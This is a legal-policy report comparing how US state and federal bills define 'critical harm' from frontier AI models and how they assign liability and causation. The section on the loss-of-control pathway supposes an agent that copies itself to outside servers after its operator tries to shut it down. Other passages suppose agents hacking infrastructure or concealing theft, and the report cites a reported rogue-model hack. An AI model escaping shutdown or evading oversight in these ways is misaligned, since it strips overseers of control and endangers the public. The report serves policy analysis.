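# Liability of AI companies for critical harm: how bills define the standard and who can sue

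## What these bills add to ordinary law, and where each one stands

Liability law determines who pays when one party's conduct injures another. Since 2024, legislators in several US states and in Congress have written bills about liability for very large harms involving the most capable AI models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid on its own. The bills often call such an event "critical harm", meaning harm above a threshold that the statute sets, usually a number of deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Some bills use the term "catastrophic harm". California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it use "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk of such harm, whether or not any harm has occurred.

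Most of the bills apply to developers, which train the models, rather than to deployers, which use the models or build them into products. Most also cover only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than a statutory amount of computation, usually 10^26 operations.

### Suing without a special statute

An injured person can already sue an AI company for compensation under state tort law, the mostly judge-made rules on civil wrongs. The usual claim is negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. For example, a driver who looks down at a phone and hits a cyclist is negligent. The cyclist must prove that each of four things is more likely than not: the driver owed a duty of care, the driver breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the law compensates that kind of harm.

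Each of those steps is harder when an AI model is involved. Daniel Didech, who sponsored Illinois's frontier AI law in the state House, said that someone had already used AI systems to attack a municipal water and drainage utility (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Suppose a resident falls ill after such an attack and sues the model's developer.

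The resident has to show that the developer owed a duty to people who may never have bought anything from it. The developer might have breached that duty by releasing the model without testing whether it would write attack code. To prove causation, the resident must show that the illness would not have happened without the breach and that the connection is close enough for the law to count it. The developer will argue that the criminals caused the illness and that their crime breaks the chain of causation. Someone with hospital bills can easily prove damage, but a café that only lost a week's trade may struggle because many state courts refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss.

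Advocates of new legislation worry most about proving breach. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, calls proof of negligence or defect "an impossible burden" while the evidence about design, training and safety choices is inside a few companies' labs. That overstates the difficulty, because a plaintiff whose suit survives early motions to dismiss can demand internal documents and question engineers under oath. But to get that far, the plaintiff must describe a specific enough failing without having seen any of that material, and must then pay experts to interpret it, which will be much harder for a single family than for a state attorney general.

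Legislatures can choose standards other than negligence. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk. A driver who sees children leaving school and still drives past at 80 miles an hour is reckless. A plaintiff alleging recklessness has to show what the driver knew as well as what a careful driver would have done. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. A demolition firm whose dynamite cracks a neighbour's foundations owes the repair bill even if its crew followed every precaution, because courts treat blasting as abnormally dangerous.

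Product liability makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products. If a new toaster catches fire in normal use, the owner can sue the maker for the damage to the kitchen, even if the owner bought the toaster from a shop. Courts have often treated software as a service or as information, so it is unsettled whether an AI model counts as a product. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a summary of another of the group's model bills, accuses the biggest AI companies of exploiting that uncertainty.

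Who receives the money matters as much as the standard. Damages are what a court orders the defendant to pay to the injured person, such as the cyclist's medical bills and lost wages. A civil penalty goes to the state. When a city fines a restaurant for a filthy kitchen, the city keeps the fine, and a customer who got food poisoning sees none of it. (Conversely, the city can collect the fine even if nobody fell ill.)

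A private right of action is a right, written into a statute, for people outside government to sue under it. Many states, for example, let tenants sue under the deposit statute when a landlord unlawfully keeps a deposit. Without that right, a tenant could only complain to an official. Illinois's new frontier AI law, SB 315, has no private right of action, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Victims therefore cannot sue over a breach of the statute, but the omission alone does not abolish the negligence claim they had before. That would take a liability shield, a provision that bars or limits claims against a developer.

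### Four jobs for a definition of critical harm

A definition of critical harm does nothing until another clause of the statute uses it, and the bills use it in four different ways.

In SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315, the definition of critical harm is part of a duty to plan and disclose. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report on new frontier models before deploying them, even if nobody has been hurt. The definition determines which dangers these documents must cover, so a company can leave out a risk of smaller harm, however likely.

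A definition can also trigger a penalty or change its size. Illinois prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so its definition of that term helps determine which statements a developer can be penalized for. The ARCH Act (*AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*), a model bill that Tsalidis (2026) drafted for the Future of Life Institute, links harm to penalty more directly. It removes the usual cap on civil penalties if the catastrophic harm is a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

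The ARCH Act mainly uses the definition to trigger liability to victims. Anyone who suffers catastrophic harm from a frontier model could sue its developer, alone or in a class action, without proving negligence or a defect. A single victim's family could not sue under the act unless the overall human toll, or the damage to property or infrastructure, crossed the threshold. Below that threshold, the family could still bring ordinary tort claims, which the act expressly preserves.

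Illinois's SB 3444 instead uses the definition of critical harm to limit developers' liability. According to the Illinois General Assembly's synopsis of *SB3444* (2026), a developer is not liable for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it has published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A broad definition therefore helps victims under the ARCH Act but hurts them under SB 3444. Oddly, a merely careless developer that published both documents would still be liable for harm too small to count as critical, but not for critical harm.

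Suppose a model gives someone the help they need to make a chemical weapon that kills 200 people. Under SB 315, the attorney general could seek a penalty if the developer had broken its disclosure duties, but the victims' families would have to rely on tort law. The ARCH Act would let the families recover damages by showing that the model caused the deaths. Under SB 3444, a developer that had published its documents would owe them nothing unless they could prove recklessness or intent.

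### From the SB 1047 veto to the present bills

California's SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, was the first of these bills to reach a governor. Besides requiring disclosure, it would have required developers to build in shutdown controls and barred them from releasing unreasonably risky models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and size. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

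The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* attributes the veto to pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbying. This is the losing side's account, since the center's lobbying affiliate had co-sponsored the bill. According to the newsletter, Newsom then convened a working group that recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener turned those recommendations into SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto.

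New York and Illinois followed the same template. By October 2026, three states had enacted frontier AI laws, all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, the House passed it unanimously, and Dougherty counts only five votes against it in the Senate. Dougherty gives its start date as January 1, 2028, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later.

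The proposals that would change what a victim can recover have made much less progress. According to the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444 went back to the state Senate's Assignments Committee in May 2026 under a rule for bills that miss a deadline.

In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. The grounds for suing developers include defective design, inadequate warnings and strict liability for unreasonably dangerous products, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* (2025). The bill would settle whether AI is a product, and it covers ordinary injuries as well as disasters. The Senate Judiciary Committee announced it as a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that would let victims sue AI companies. It was referred to that committee the day it was introduced, which is its last recorded action according to BillTrack50 (2025).

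The FRONTIER Act belongs with the state disclosure laws. Representative Jay Obernolte's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), describes audits, incident reporting and a uniform national standard, but does not mention compensation for victims. LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the bill before two House committees. Senators were meanwhile discussing a duty of care for AI developers. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Companies would answer to an official under such a duty, which would not necessarily give an injured person a legal claim.

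In the autumn of 2026, Congress turned its attention to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Hawley argued at a Senate hearing on September 30 that technology firms should be liable for attacks by their agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes this position as at odds with the White House and much of his party. He and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Existing federal hacking law requires that a person acted knowingly or intentionally, and there may be no such person when an agent breaks into a computer without instructions to do so.

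A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a lead sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, took up liability separately in her draft CLAIM Act. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*) for damages (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The Future of Life Institute published the ARCH Act, a template for state legislatures, on July 24, 2026, with Tsalidis's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026).

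| Bill | Sponsor | Latest recorded step | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Sen. Scott Wiener | Governor Newsom vetoed it | September 29, 2024 | Center for AI Safety |
| California SB 53 | Sen. Scott Wiener | Governor Newsom signed it; now law | September 29, 2025 | AEI |
| New York RAISE Act, with amendment S.8828 | Sen. Andrew Gounardes, Assemblymember Alex Bores | Governor Hochul signed the act, and S.8828 then overhauled it; the amended law takes effect January 1, 2027 | December 2025; amendment 2026 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
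| Illinois SB 315 | Sen. Mary Edly-Allen, Rep. Daniel Didech | Governor Pritzker signed it; takes effect in stages from January 1, 2027 | July 6, 2026 | Dougherty |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Sen. Bill Cunningham | Back in the Senate Assignments Committee | May 22, 2026 | Illinois General Assembly |
| AI LEAD Act (S.2937) | Sens. Dick Durbin, Josh Hawley | In the Senate Judiciary Committee | September 29, 2025 | BillTrack50 |
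| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four others | In two House committees | July 23, 2026 | LegiScan |
| Hawley-Murphy bill on AI agents | Sens. Josh Hawley, Chris Murphy | Introduction in the Senate | Reported October 1, 2026 | Graham |
| CLAIM Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Draft | October 7, 2026 | Wu |
| ARCH Act | Future of Life Institute | Model text for state legislatures | July 24, 2026 | Tsalidis |

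The bills still in committee will lapse if they don't pass before their legislature's term ends, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the 104th Illinois General Assembly ends later that month.

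## How bills define critical harm

A definition of critical harm usually has three parts: how large the harm must be, how the model must have contributed to it, and which losses do not count. An event must satisfy every part, so a disaster that is easily large enough can still fall outside a bill if the model contributed in a way the bill does not list.

### Size

The California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), had the lowest dollar threshold of any of these texts, $500 million. It gave no figure for deaths and instead used the phrase "mass casualties", which it did not define. Mass casualties were the only measure for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a radiological device that closed a port for a year but injured nobody could have qualified only under a catch-all for "other grave harms"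 of comparable severity. None of the later texts has a catch-all.

Later bills set a minimum number of deaths or serious injuries. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it, required "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" or at least $1 billion of damages. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), known as SB 3444, uses the same two figures.

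The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. It doubled the dollar figure in California's earlier SB 1047 and replaced "mass casualties" with a specific number. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, uses the same numbers. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, in the text the Illinois Senate engrossed. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the enacted Illinois definition "virtually identical" to California's and New York's.

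New York has lowered its threshold from 100 people to "more than fifty people", so older summaries of the RAISE Act are out of date. When Governor Hochul signed the original act, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed them on March 27, 2026. The amending bill, S.8828 (New York State Senate (2026)), repeals the old article and adopts California's definition. The lower threshold broadens the definition, but most of the other changes narrow it.

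The ARCH Act counts deaths and injuries separately. Tsalidis set the thresholds at 100 deaths, 500 people with "substantial physical injury or illness", or more than $1 billion in property damage. A chemical release that killed 60 people and seriously injured 300 would miss both the death and injury thresholds, though it would be large enough under every other text that sets a number. The ARCH Act also covers "significant disruption of critical infrastructure", with no minimum number of casualties or dollar amount. The draft does not explain how long or how widespread an outage must be to count as significant, and the parties would probably dispute that first.

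| Text | People | Property | How the harm adds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million or more, except for weapons | A series of cyberattacks counts together |
| Original RAISE Act | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | $1 billion or more, in money or property | No rule |
| SB 3444 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | $1 billion or more, in property | No rule |
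| SB 53, SB 315, amended RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident |
| ARCH Act | 100 or more deaths, or 500 or more people injured or ill | More than $1 billion, or disruption of critical infrastructure | Twelve-month totals for people and property |

Disasters can easily injure more people than they kill, so whether one qualifies as critical harm can depend on what counts as a "serious injury". None of the texts that use the phrase defines it. Summaries often omit injuries. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), first describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", although the definition it reproduces a page later includes serious injuries.

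SB 1047 would also have raised its dollar figures every year with consumer prices, but SB 53 has no such adjustment. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys today, so SB 53's property damage threshold will slowly fall in real terms while its threshold for human casualties stays the same.

### Risk before the event, harm after it

SB 1047, the original RAISE Act, SB 3444 and the ARCH Act define a harm that has happened. California's SB 53 instead defines "a foreseeable and material risk" of such harm, and New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act later took the same approach. Investigators can count injuries and repair costs after a disaster, but a developer has to estimate the risk beforehand. The statutes do not state how probable a disaster must be before the risk is material, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths could reasonably be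 judged material or immaterial.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Read literally, this excludes a disaster that nobody could have foreseen, because the statute counts only foreseeable risks as catastrophic. However, critical safety incidents also include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, so developers must report such an incident even if it was unforeseeable and harmed only one person. The U.S. House of Representatives text covers any loss of control, with or without a casualty.

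A legislature that wanted to turn SB 53 into a compensation law would have to change the definition, which would otherwise require victims to prove that the harm was foreseeable. Foreseeability is one of the main questions in a negligence case, and strict liability is supposed to spare victims most of that case.

### Pathways

The weapons pathway appears in every text except the ARCH Act, which has no list of pathways. SB 1047, the original RAISE Act and SB 3444 refer to "the creation or use" of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. SB 53 is more demanding, because the model must provide "expert-level assistance". A chatbot that explains at a textbook level how nerve agents affect the body would not meet that description, whereas one that corrected a failed synthesis step might. The FRONTIER Act drops the test of expertise and asks for "assistance that is not publicly available".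 (SB 1047, SB 53, SB 315 and the amended RAISE Act deal with public information only through a separate exclusion.)

The FRONTIER Act also adds "cyber weapon" to the list, which addresses a gap in the state laws. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang directs a model step by step while breaking into a hospital network, people are supervising the attack, so the cyberattack pathway does not apply. Nor does the weapons pathway, since malware is not a chemical or nuclear weapon. A person was also behind the attack on a water and drainage utility that Didech described while promoting Illinois's law, so on this reading his law would not treat the risk of a deadlier version as catastrophic. Under the FRONTIER Act, the question would be whether the gang's code is a cyber weapon, a term the bill does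 not define.

SB 1047 would have covered the gang, because its cyberattack pathway applied to a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" an attack, regardless of who was in charge. But the target had to be critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. Electronic theft from a bank would have needed a different pathway. SB 53 does not restrict targets.

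SB 53, SB 315, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act treat loss of control as a separate pathway to critical harm. California's SB 53 describes it as a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The model does not have to do anything resembling a crime. For example, an agent that copies itself to outside servers after its operator tries to shut it down has evaded control, and if that contributes to 51 deaths, the harm falls within this pathway whatever the agent did next. SB 1047, the original RAISE Act and SB 3444 have no equivalent, so they cover harm from an escaped model only if its conduct fits another pathway.

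This pathway and the one for unsupervised cyberattacks stopped being hypothetical in July 2026. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that a hack by a rogue OpenAI model was followed by a House bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. Such an incident may do far too little damage to count as critical harm under a definition based on results, but it can still be good evidence that a much larger incident is foreseeable, which matters under a definition based on risk.

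The last pathway is conduct without meaningful human involvement that would be a crime if a person did it. The bills differ on how little human involvement there must be. SB 1047 covered conduct with only "limited" human oversight, intervention or supervision. An early print of the RAISE Act from the New York State Senate had "limited human intervention", and the version that passed changed this to "no meaningful human intervention". SB 53 refers to oversight and supervision as well as intervention. If an engineer watches an agent on a dashboard all night but never intervenes, the agent's conduct meets this condition in the original RAISE Act and SB 3444. Under SB 53, a developer could argue that the engineer was providing meaningful oversight and that the pathway therefore did not apply.

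The bills also differ on which crimes count. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act covered any offence in the state's penal code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. SB 3444 also includes offences of ordinary negligence. SB 53 has a short list that omits arson and manslaughter: murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretense. Suppose an unsupervised agent recklessly overrides a chemical plant's safety limits and 120 workers die. If a human operator had done the same, a prosecutor would first consider manslaughter. Manslaughter qualifies under the original RAISE Act but isn't on SB 53's list, so the deaths would count under SB 53 only if the agent had also escaped someone's control.

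The Assembly committee's analysis, following the International AI Safety Report, groups the dangers of frontier models into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The pathways in SB 53 cover parts of the first two groups but leave out systemic risk, which includes the danger that a flaw in one model affects the many hospitals or banks that rely on it. A dosing error that killed 200 patients across a hospital chain would involve no weapon, attack or escape, but it would count under the ARCH Act, whose only test is whether the model caused enough harm.

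### Matching a crime of intent to a model

The bills tell a court to imagine that a human committed the conduct, but they do not say what that human was thinking. This matters because most serious crimes have a mental element. Suppose an agent that handles a company's payments moves $3 million from a client's account into another one. A human clerk who did the same would be guilty of theft if he meant to keep the money, but not if he had misread an account number.

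One way to establish an AI agent's intent is to infer it from behaviour, as juries usually do with people. A jury would have little trouble convicting a clerk who forged an invoice, split the money into sums too small to trigger an alert and then deleted the log. Under this approach, the same conduct by an agent would be evidence of intent. This avoids debate about whether models have minds, but it works less well for a single unexplained action, because there is no pattern to reveal a plan.

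Another approach is to examine what the agent was trying to do, using its instructions, its written reasoning and its records of earlier steps. This might distinguish an agent that was trying to steal from one that made a mistake, even when both took the same action. But the developer or the deployer holds most of this evidence, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour. A defendant could also argue that "intent" in a criminal code refers to a human state of mind, which no log file can establish. However, that reading would leave the pathway with almost nothing to cover, and courts generally avoid readings that make a provision pointless.

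Drafters have used several approaches to avoid having to prove an AI agent's intent. SB 53 lists a cyberattack as an alternative to the crimes, so nobody has to show that the agent meant to break in, whereas existing federal hacking law requires knowledge or intent. SB 3444 includes crimes of negligence, which depend on how far the conduct fell below that of a careful person and hardly at all on anyone's state of mind. This makes the criminal pathway easier to satisfy, which in that bill gives more developers access to the liability shield. Tsalidis avoided the question by having no criminal pathway and by barring developers from arguing in their defence that the model acted autonomously or had its own intent.

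The difficulty is also less pressing under the disclosure laws. A developer writing a safety framework can test whether its model is able to steal unsupervised, and nobody has to decide what an agent intended in a particular incident. A court applying SB 3444 to an actual disaster would have to decide what the agent intended.

### Falling share prices

SB 53 and the laws modelled on it exclude losses in the value of equity, such as company shares. In the words of the California Legislature, such a loss "does not count as damage to or loss of property". The amended RAISE Act and SB 315 repeat the rule, and the FRONTIER Act puts it in the definition of property.

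Without this exclusion, even a modest hack of a large listed company could exceed the $1 billion threshold. If an agent broke into a utility worth $40 billion, repairs might cost $50 million, while a 4 percent drop in the share price would wipe out $1.6 billion of market value. SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible property", and shares are intangible property, so the shareholders' loss would put the incident over the threshold. Counting that loss would also count part of the repair bill twice, since buyers pay less for a company that is about to spend money on repairs.

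The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the exclusion of lost share value among the changes that narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. A fall in share prices is a real loss for people whose pension funds hold the shares, but prices can recover within days. If the threshold counted these losses, whether an incident met it would depend on the date they were measured.

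SB 1047's definitions, the original RAISE Act, SB 3444 and the ARCH Act do not mention equity. This omission could hurt victims under SB 3444. Suppose a model causes $300 million of physical damage and the affected companies lose $800 million in market value. A developer could argue that the harm totals $1.1 billion, which would make it critical and trigger the bill's liability shield. If the bill excluded equity, the total would be $300 million, and the owners of the damaged property could sue for negligence as usual.

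The bills also describe other financial losses differently. The original RAISE Act covered damages to "rights in money or property", while SB 3444 covers only "rights in property". A factory that loses a week's production in a blackout has lost money it expected to earn. That seems to fit the RAISE Act's wording, but it's doubtful that anyone would call it a loss of property.

### A single incident or a year's total

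SB 53 requires more than $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident", so it may not cover smaller losses that add up to that amount. For example, an unsupervised agent might phone elderly people, imitate their grandchildren's voices and persuade 60,000 of them to send $20,000 each over a year. The losses would total $1.2 billion, but each call looks like a separate incident costing $20,000.

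The state could reply that one agent running one scheme is one incident. SB 53 does not define "incident". In a similar dispute over insurance after the September 11 attacks, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers spent years litigating whether two hijacked planes amounted to one occurrence or two. Juries reached different answers for different insurers because the policy wordings differed. SB 1047 dealt with the problem for cyberattacks by including a "series of cyberattacks", but it had no similar phrase for fraud.

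The ARCH Act adds up property damage "in the aggregate over any twelve (12) month period", which seems to fit the telephone scheme well. But Tsalidis's draft refers only to "damage to property", whereas SB 53 refers to damage to property or loss of it. A developer facing $1.2 billion in claims would point out that the agent took people's savings but didn't damage any property. The version of the RAISE Act that New York has replaced fits the scheme best, because it refers to "rights in money" and has no single-incident rule.

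The ARCH Act adds up the deaths and injuries caused by all the models that one developer makes or controls, so it covers harm that accumulates slowly. If a popular assistant gives dangerous medication advice and 100 people die in unconnected cases between March and the following February, the developer becomes strictly liable for all of them. Mass-market products often do harm through separate cases like these, and each family has lost as much as it would have in an explosion. But when the first person dies in March, neither the developer nor the family can tell whether strict liability applies, because that depends on 99 other deaths. The family would at least have time to find out, since the draft allows six years to sue from the discovery of the injury.

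The property clause does not repeat the reference to a single developer. A broad reading might let a plaintiff add up damage from several companies' models, which the drafter probably did not intend.

### One power-grid attack under every definition

An AI agent breaks into a power grid's control system and disables it, with no human directing the attack. The blackout kills or seriously injures 70 people and causes $900 million in property loss.

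If a model conducted a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused 70 casualties and more than $500 million in damage, the attack would have been a critical harm under SB 1047. The damage would have been enough to meet the definition, so a court would not have had to decide whether 70 casualties count as mass casualties.

An attack that harms fewer than 100 people and causes less than $1 billion in damage is not a critical harm under the original RAISE Act or SB 3444. Falling below these thresholds helps victims under SB 3444, because the bill's liability shield does not apply and they can still sue for negligence. It would have hurt them under the original RAISE Act, because developers would not have had to guard against such an attack.

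SB 53, SB 315, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all cover the attack, assuming that someone could have foreseen a material risk of it. The 70 casualties exceed the bills' threshold of 50, the blackout is a single incident, and the agent carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The ARCH Act also covers the attack because disabling a power grid is a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, even though the attack falls short of that act's thresholds for deaths, injuries and property.

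Small changes to the facts alter the answers:

| Text | As described | 40 people hurt, not 70 | A hacker directs the agent | $1.1 billion lost, not $900 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original RAISE Act | No | No | No | Yes, if the attack matches a crime |
| SB 3444 | No | No | No | Yes, if the attack matches a crime |
| SB 53, SB 315, amended RAISE Act | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes |
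| FRONTIER Act | Yes | No | Yes, if the code is a "cyber weapon" | Yes |
| ARCH Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entry is "probably not" because one could argue that a hacker who tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards has caused the model to evade its developer's control.

Suppose instead that there was no break-in. The utility had put the agent in charge of balancing the grid, and the agent overloaded the lines through an error of judgment, leaving the same 70 people dead or injured. SB 53 probably does not apply, because a mistake by an authorised system is hard to describe as a cyberattack and involves neither murder nor escape from human control. SB 1047 might have applied if the same error by a human controller would have been gross negligence punishable under the penal code. Only the ARCH Act clearly applies. The other definitions are aimed mainly at attacks, weapons and runaway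 models, and are a poor fit for a very large accident.

### How high the threshold should be

The main argument for a high threshold is that special rules are justified only where ordinary law is inadequate. The ARCH Act's findings describe harms so large that no victim, deployer or downstream company could absorb them or insure against them. A high threshold also keeps a developer's safety framework focused on a few severe dangers. If the framework had to cover every possible injury, the plan for preventing a biological attack might be hard to find among plans for lesser harms.

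AI cases are hard to prove even with fewer than 50 casualties, and a single bereaved family is less able to overcome that difficulty than the families of 60 victims together. Two developers can also release equally dangerous models with equally little testing, and chance factors such as the time of day may determine whether an incident injures 49 people or 51.

One argument for a low threshold is that smaller incidents tend to come first. The Assembly committee quotes the International AI Safety Report on the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. A threshold of five deaths would produce evidence sooner than one of 50, and courts would have decided some cases before the worst incident happened. SB 53 already takes a similar approach by requiring reports of a single death after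 a loss of control.

The objection to a low threshold is that models have so many users that routine accidents would soon meet it. Officials who received hundreds of reports a month might miss an important one. That is a good reason to keep routine accidents out of a disaster-reporting system, but a weaker reason to deny compensation, because courts already handle many such accidents.

A bill can also do without a threshold. The AI LEAD Act covers ordinary injuries as well as disasters, so nobody has to argue about what counts as a single incident or whether a share price is property. Damages already rise with the harm, so a developer that injures 1,000 people pays roughly a thousand times as much as one that injures a single person. The strongest argument for a threshold is that strict liability would make developers pay for every harm their models caused, however careful they had been.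 They would become insurers for every scam email and every piece of bad advice, and might withdraw useful products. A threshold prevents that, but so does requiring victims to prove a defect, and that requirement doesn't exclude anyone because too few people were hurt.

On balance, thresholds are easiest to justify in disclosure laws, because someone has to decide in advance which dangers a developer must study. They are harder to justify in a compensation law, where damages can reflect the size of the harm. They are hardest to justify in a liability shield like SB 3444's, which protects a careless developer only if the harm is large enough.

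## When a harm counts as caused by the model

To hold a company liable for a disaster of any size, someone has to connect the disaster to a model and the model to the company. This is fairly easy when an agent disables a power grid with nobody directing it, but harder when a person commits the crime and the model only helped.

### Factual cause and proximate cause

Under the but-for test, a defendant's conduct is a factual cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without that conduct. The plaintiff identifies a particular injury and particular wrongful conduct, and must prove the link between them to the usual more-likely-than-not standard, which courts often describe as a likelihood above 50 percent (Robertson 2009).

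In a negligence case, the developer's carelessness must have caused the harm. If a developer skipped a safety test that would have missed the danger anyway, skipping it did not cause the harm, even if the attackers could not have succeeded without the model. Under strict liability, nobody has to identify a careless act. Victims can establish causation by showing that the harm would not have happened if the developer had never released the model, which is easier to prove.

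The but-for test fails when two causes were each sufficient to produce the harm. If two arsonists' fires merge and destroy a house that either fire would have destroyed alone, each arsonist could truthfully claim that the house would have burned anyway. Courts can still hold both responsible if each fire was a "substantial factor". The same problem would arise if an attacker got the same instructions from two companies' models. According to Weigand (2019), lawyers now invoke "substantial factor" in any case with several causes, and courts use it for both factual and proximate cause.

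Proximate cause limits how far liability extends along a chain of factual causes. Open Casebook, an online collection of legal teaching materials, gives the example of a minor car collision that leads to a patient receiving less expert medical care, which affects his wife. It quotes Jonathan Zittrain, who sums up the subject as "fortuity". Suppose a model polishes someone's job application, and the applicant is hired by a chemical plant and poisons the town. The poisoning might not have happened without the model, but a court would almost certainly treat that connection as a coincidence.

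### Enabling a harm and contributing to it

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model or its developer's activities. SB 53, SB 315, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act instead cover a risk that the developer's activities will "materially contribute" to the harm. None of them defines "materially".

Enabling something means making it possible. A locksmith who opens a vault for a gang enables the robbery, while a friend who helps carry the bags contributes to it. A developer accused of enabling an attack can therefore argue that the attackers were already capable of it. That argument is weaker against "materially contribute", which can cover help the attackers did not need. Trivial help, such as correcting the spelling in a terrorist's lab notes, presumably does not count under either phrase.

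SB 53 requires a material contribution to the harm as well as expert-level help with the weapon. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) nonetheless describes the bill's "expert-level assistance" as a lower bar than "caused or materially enabled". The Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), published three months later, more sensibly calls it "a relatively high standard".

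The bills also differ on which of a developer's activities count. SB 53 covers "development, storage, use, or deployment", according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Storage matters because thieves might steal a model from a badly protected server. The New York State Senate's early print of the RAISE Act included "creation", but the version that passed did not. Under the passed version, if a model had escaped and killed people during training, the state would have had to argue that training counted as "use".

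The ARCH Act covers only harm "caused by" a model, with no reference to enabling or contributing to harm. Victims would still have to prove causation, and the draft has no special rule for cases where a human attacker used the model.

### When a person commits the crime

A deliberate crime can break the chain of causation between an earlier careless act and an injury. Courts are less willing to find such a break when the risk of that crime is what made the earlier act careless. A hotel that leaves its master keys on an unattended desk can't escape liability by blaming the burglar who took one, because burglars are the reason to lock the keys away. Developers likewise train models to refuse requests for weapons because they expect some users to make such requests.

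*The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a law review article, predicts that an intervening human act will usually reduce an AI developer's liability without removing it. Its example is Tesla, which pointed to the driver's negligence after a fatal 2016 crash involving Autopilot. But that driver was at most careless, unlike someone who uses an AI model to plan a fatal poisoning. A jury might assign the poisoner 90 percent of the responsibility, and poisoners rarely have the money to pay that share of the damages.

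New York's legislature tried to write its own rule. Under the early print, harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely". The bill that the New York State Senate passed imposed three conditions instead:

1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
2. The other person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
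3. A different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

(Gluck's chart reverses the third condition, so that the harm must have been unpreventable.)

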